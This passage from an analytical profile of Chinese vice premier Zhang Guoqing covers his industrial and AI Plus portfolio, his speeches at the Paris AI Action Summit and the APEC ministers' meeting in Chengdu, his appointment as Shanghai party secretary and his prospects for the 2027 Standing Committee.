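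Ma was the third member of the current Politburo to fall, after two generals, according to Associated Press' *China expels Politburo member Ma Xingrui in Xi's anti-corruption campaign* (2026). The fourth was Chen Jining, an environmental scientist, whom Zhang replaced in Shanghai. Excluding the generals, one of the five members in Wu's group and one of the other 17 had fallen. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

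Li Ganjie kept his Politburo seat but lost much of his influence over officials' careers. Wu's first paper had predicted that Li would head the Organization Department and might use it to promote younger people from the arms industry. Li got the job in 2023, but in April 2025 he swapped posts with Shi Taifeng, the head of the United Front Work Department, which manages the party's relations with people outside it. Li still held that post in November 2026, when he briefed non-party figures on a Central Committee meeting, Xinhua reported.

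Liu Guozhong and Yuan Jiajun still held the posts they had taken up soon after the 2022 congress. Liu inspected winter wheat in Shandong as vice premier on 29 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses solid winter agricultural production* (2026). Yuan was chairing Chongqing's party committee in early December, according to *市委常委会举行会议* (2026) on CQNews, the city's official news site.

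The arms industry fared worse. At its October 2026 meeting, the Central Committee announced disciplinary cases against 34 people, including four leaders of the nuclear, space and other defence industries, according to Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026). Scholars it cites think most of those leaders were disciplined because of links to Zhang Youxia, a general whom Xi had removed from the top of the military command. If they are right, Zhang Guoqing was at less risk, because the danger came from ties to particular generals and he had spent the past decade in civilian government. Five weeks after the meeting, the party put him in charge of Shanghai as well.

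## Vice premier since 2023: industry, technology and the Paris AI summit

### The portfolio

Zhang became vice premier on 12 March 2023. The State Council does not normally publish which ministries each vice premier oversees, and the CV that Xinhua released in December 2026 gives his title but not his portfolio. Journalists infer his portfolio from the meetings he addresses and the places he inspects. Lianhe Zaobao lists industry and information technology, emergency management and work safety. State-owned enterprises belong on the list too, since in July 2023 Zhang addressed the national meeting that launched a three-year programme to reform them.

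Much of this work is familiar to Zhang from his time as an arms executive. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology regulates manufacturing and telecommunications and contains the agency that supervises the defence industry. As head of Norinco Group, Zhang answered to this ministry and to SASAC, the group's owner, and he now oversees both.

Ding Xuexiang is responsible for science policy and heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, a party body that sets research priorities. AI is relevant to both Ding's job and Zhang's, because it is a field of research and also a tool for factories.

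Zhang's emergency management duties include travelling to disaster sites. After an earthquake killed at least 126 people in Tibet on 7 January 2025, the leadership sent him there to direct the relief work. He also represents the government abroad. In December 2024 he visited Iran, three decades after leaving Norinco's Tehran office. His time there may have made him a natural choice, though Chinese vice premiers make many such trips.

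### What he asks of companies

AI Plus is the government's programme for using artificial intelligence across industry and services. Premier Li Qiang introduced the name in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024, and the State Council published a detailed plan in August 2025. The plan set targets of more than 70 per cent adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Zhang does not run the programme, which the state planning agency coordinates, but he oversees ministries responsible for much of its industrial part.

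He promotes it mainly on inspection tours. On such a tour, a leader visits a few companies, talks to local officials and makes general demands, which state media then publish. Provincial governments read the reports for clues to what Beijing will support.

In late June 2026 Zhang spent three days in Zhejiang province, where he visited companies working on brain-computer interfaces, robotics and textiles, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses deep integration of sci-tech, industrial innovation* (2026). He wanted "application scenarios" to drive AI Plus, which means starting from a task in a factory or shop and building the AI system to fit it. He also called for faster work on agents and on models trained or adapted for a single industry. He asked companies to invest more in basic research and to overcome "core technology bottlenecks", the official term for components, machines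 and software that China still struggles to make itself.

He had been asking for much the same since his first year in the job. *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists his earlier tours. In Shaanxi in October 2023 he talked about using AI to upgrade manufacturing. In Anhui in April 2024 he visited a robot maker, a carmaker and the AI company iFLYTEK, and called for a coordinated approach to general-purpose and specialised models. According to the newsletter, Zhang sees AI primarily as a matter of industrial development.

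His later tours support that reading. In Jiangsu at the start of November 2026, he urged support for small, specialised manufacturers and asked large companies to open their supply chains to them, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges strengthening advanced manufacturing* (2026). A week later, while visiting makers of instruments and medical equipment in Shanghai, he called for breakthroughs in basic processes, materials and components, as Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses sustained improvement in industrial innovation capacity* (2026) reports. Neither account mentions AI by name, only "intelligent" manufacturing or industry. AI seems to interest him as one way of improving factories.

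Geopolitechs also credits him with a strong personal interest in AI, citing his visits in 2018, as mayor of Tianjin, to the AI institutes of two local universities. He advised both to find ways to turn their research into products. But Tianjin had just announced its AI fund, so any mayor would have had reason to visit.

Some of his demands conflict. In Shanghai he called for a stronger effort to curb "involution-style" competition, the Chinese term for price wars that leave a whole industry with little profit. Companies in a price war can't easily pay for the basic research he wants from them. But in Jiangsu he called for emerging industries to expand quickly, and price wars often start when Beijing names a promising industry and many provinces subsidise it at once. The whole government has this problem, and nothing from his tours suggests that he has his own solution.

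### Why Zhang went to Paris

On 7 February 2025, three days before the AI Action Summit opened in Paris, China's foreign ministry announced that Zhang would attend as Xi Jinping's special representative, which meant he spoke for the president as well as the government. He was much more senior than the vice minister of science and technology who, according to Geopolitechs, had led the Chinese delegation to the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023.

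The obvious explanation for the choice of Zhang is his portfolio. Dang, in *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*, introduced him as a vice premier in charge of industrial policies. The Chinese government gave a different reason. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on February 7, 2025* (2025), Lin said that Xi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024 in which China expressed its willingness to take part. He described Zhang's attendance as a step to carry out the two leaders' understandings. This explains why China sent a senior delegation but not why Zhang led it.

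Press reports had said that Ding Xuexiang would attend. *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) listed him on 4 February among the most prominent expected guests, and Africanews (2025) still reported on 10 February that he was coming, after Beijing had announced Zhang. Rojas cites no Chinese source for Ding's attendance. Beijing may have changed its mind, or French officials and reporters may have assumed that it would send Ding, the most senior vice premier.

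Zhang's portfolio probably led to his trip to Paris, though perhaps only once Ding was not going. Ding had been in Europe only three weeks earlier, for the World Economic Forum in Davos. Zhang's fields were the closest to AI after Ding's. Of the other two vice premiers, He Lifeng handled trade and finance and had new American tariffs to deal with that week, and Liu Guozhong worked mostly on agriculture and health.

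### The Paris speech

On 10 February, Zhang said China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share achievements in AI, and to build "a community with a shared future for mankind", according to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025). He called on governments to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

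The Chinese word for "security", *anquan*, also means "safety", so the English version may make this part of the speech sound more military than it was. This part was brief, and Xinhua's account mentions no specific danger from AI and no measure against one, such as testing models before release. The offer to share achievements was also general, with no technology, sum of money or date specified.

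Zhang met Macron the same day and conveyed Xi's greetings. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and said that France firmly upheld its strategic autonomy, meaning its freedom to act independently of larger powers. Beijing welcomes such statements from US allies, and the meeting may have mattered as much to China as the speech.

China signed the summit's closing statement, which called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe. RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that the United States and Britain did not sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. In his speech, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation.

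Reports differ on how many countries signed. Xinhua mentioned leaders and senior representatives from more than 30 countries, while Cao (2025), in *China pursues AI development benefiting all*, counted 58 countries including China, plus the European Union and the African Union. Xinhua's lower figure also appears in its caption to the summit's group photograph, so it probably covers only countries with senior figures present.

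The statement was not binding, and China gave up nothing by signing it. But because the United States and Britain did not sign, Zhang's signature let Beijing present itself as the more cooperative of the two leading AI powers. That was largely luck, since Zhang had no control over either government's decision.

### Chengdu, and whose words they were

Zhang gave a similar speech on 23 July 2026, when he opened a meeting of digital and AI ministers from APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, in the south-western city of Chengdu. More than 170 representatives attended. His text stayed close to the keynote speech Xi had given six days earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

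| Theme | Zhang in Paris, February 2025 | Zhang in Chengdu, July 2026 | Earlier official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common purpose | A community with a shared future for mankind | An Asia-Pacific community | Xi's foreign policy; theme of the APEC meeting |
| Safety | Safeguard security | AI as a source of common prosperity and common security | China's 2023 initiative on AI governance; Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 |
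| Industry | AI as a driver of industrial transformation | Innovation, industrial development and application scenarios | Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 |
| Sharing | Share achievements, spread benefits | Open-source cooperation, shared standards, more infrastructure | "Open and win-win" cooperation in Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 |
| Governance | Improve global governance | A fair and equitable global system | Xi's speech of 17 July 2026 |

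The language Zhang used in Paris was already standard. "A community with a shared future for mankind" is a key principle of Xi's foreign policy, according to Digital Watch's *Beijing signals willingness to share AI progress*. The phrase appears in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023 and Zhang cited in his speech. The initiative's text, which China (2025) later submitted to a United Nations panel on science and technology, also gives equal weight to development and security.

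Zhang began his Chengdu speech by quoting Xi by name on AI as a new engine of growth and a force for common prosperity and security, according to Xinhua's *张国清出席2026年亚太经合组织数字和人工智能部长会议开幕式并致辞* (2026). The agency's English report, *China stands ready to deepen digital, AI practical cooperation with all parties* (2026), omits the quotation and attributes the whole message to Zhang, so foreign readers could easily mistake Xi's ideas for Zhang's. Zhang also used other phrases from the Shanghai speech without attribution. One was Xi's line about advancing innovation, industry and application scenarios together, which a Shanghai researcher had already quoted in an 18 July interview with Yicai (2026), a financial news outlet.

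Zhang's speech differed from Xi's mostly in what it left out. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places in AI over five years and promised cooperation centres for several regional blocs, while Xinhua's reports of Zhang's speech contain no new offers. The head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, summarising Xi's speech for Yicai, listed how to hold the line on safety as one of its four main points. Zhang also made four points, but the last was about "AI for good" and coordinating rules and standards, and he mentioned safety only in the quotation from Xi and a phrase about the secure flow of data. He may have said little about safety because he was addressing digital ministers, and the choice also fits his interest in industry.

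No policy line in either speech is clearly Zhang's own. The most specific passage in Paris was just the invitation to the developers' conference. A vice premier speaking as the president's representative has almost no room to depart from the agreed text, so the speeches are good evidence of China's position on AI but show little of what Zhang himself thinks. His factory tours are probably better evidence of his views, because there he at least chooses among official themes.

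### Shanghai

The authorities announced on 24 November 2026 that they were investigating Chen Jining, the party secretary of Shanghai, for suspected severe violations of discipline and law. He was the first serving holder of the post to be investigated since 2006, according to CNA's *China investigates Shanghai party chief Chen Jining, Xinhua says* (2026). On 7 December, Caixin reported that Zhang would succeed him.

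Zhang remains vice premier. Xinhua announced that he would serve "concurrently" in Shanghai, and CNA's *China's Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing will serve as Shanghai party chief* (2026) says the same. The announcements don't mention his portfolio. He may keep all of it, but colleagues will probably have to take over some of the daily work because Shanghai has about 25 million people and is more than 1,000 kilometres from Beijing.

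The appointment has a precedent from 2012, when the party dismissed Bo Xilai as secretary of Chongqing and sent Vice Premier Zhang Dejiang, who also oversaw industry, to run the city. He kept both posts until that autumn's party congress, when he joined the Standing Committee and handed Chongqing to a successor. Kou Chien-wen, a political scientist at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, told Lianhe Zaobao that Zhang Guoqing's appointment resembles this one. He thinks the leadership wants stability before the 2027 congress. An official from outside the Politburo would immediately have looked like a candidate to join it, but Zhang Guoqing is already a member, so his arrival gives no indication of who will be promoted.

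Zhang toured Shanghai on 9 and 10 November, two weeks before Chen's fall. The timing was more likely a coincidence than preparation for the job, because he had toured Jiangsu the week before and said much the same in both places.

At his first meeting with the city's officials, Zhang told them to take Chen's case as a warning and to stay in line with Xi. He also repeated Beijing's assignment for the city, to become an international centre for the economy, finance, trade, shipping and technological innovation. AI is a large part of the innovation goal. In July the city's leaders, then under Chen, had promised more computing power, better training data and stronger safety supervision of AI, as well as support for the new World AI Cooperation Organization, Yicai reported. As vice premier Zhang could only urge local governments to take such steps, but in Shanghai he is responsible for carrying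 them out. The results will therefore be easier to attribute to him than the effects of his remarks on tours.

### The Standing Committee in 2027

The Shanghai post has often led to a place in the national leadership. The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026) calls it a springboard and cites Xi, who held it for a few months in 2007. Eight of the nine people who served as full party secretary between 1987 and 2022 joined the Standing Committee.

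| Party secretary of Shanghai | Years | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang Zemin | 1987–1989 | Party leader, 1989 |
| Zhu Rongji | 1989–1991 | Vice premier, 1991; Standing Committee, 1992; later premier |
| Wu Bangguo | 1991–1994 | Vice premier, 1995; Standing Committee, 2002 |
| Huang Ju | 1994–2002 | Standing Committee, 2002 |
| Chen Liangyu | 2002–2006 | Dismissed; sentenced to 18 years in prison, 2008 |
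| Xi Jinping | 2007 | Standing Committee, 2007; party leader, 2012 |
| Yu Zhengsheng | 2007–2012 | Standing Committee, 2012 |
| Han Zheng | 2012–2017 | Standing Committee, 2017 |
| Li Qiang | 2017–2022 | Standing Committee, 2022; premier, 2023 |
| Chen Jining | 2022–2026 | Under investigation |

The list makes Zhang's chances look better than they are. The party usually gave Shanghai to people it already meant to promote, so the post partly reflected prospects they already had. Zhang got it at short notice because his predecessor had fallen. If Kou is right, the leadership chose him because the appointment would not signal a promotion.

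His age is a firmer advantage. Ding and Tang pointed out in 2024 that the party's age rules leave him eligible for the Standing Committee in 2027. By custom, leaders aged 67 or younger at a congress may stay or move up, and those aged 68 or older retire. Xi has not applied this custom consistently. In 2022 he stayed on at 69 and kept a 72-year-old general in the Politburo, while two members of the Standing Committee retired at 67.

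Zhang, the second-youngest member of the Politburo, will be 63 at the 2027 congress. Of the Standing Committee's seven current members, all except Ding Xuexiang will be 68 or older. Even if Xi and one or two others stay, several seats should come free, and Zhang has fewer rivals for them than he did a year ago. Many observers considered Chen Jining a good candidate until November. If Zhang wins a seat, the custom of retiring at 68 would limit him to one term, because he will be 68 at the following congress in 2032.
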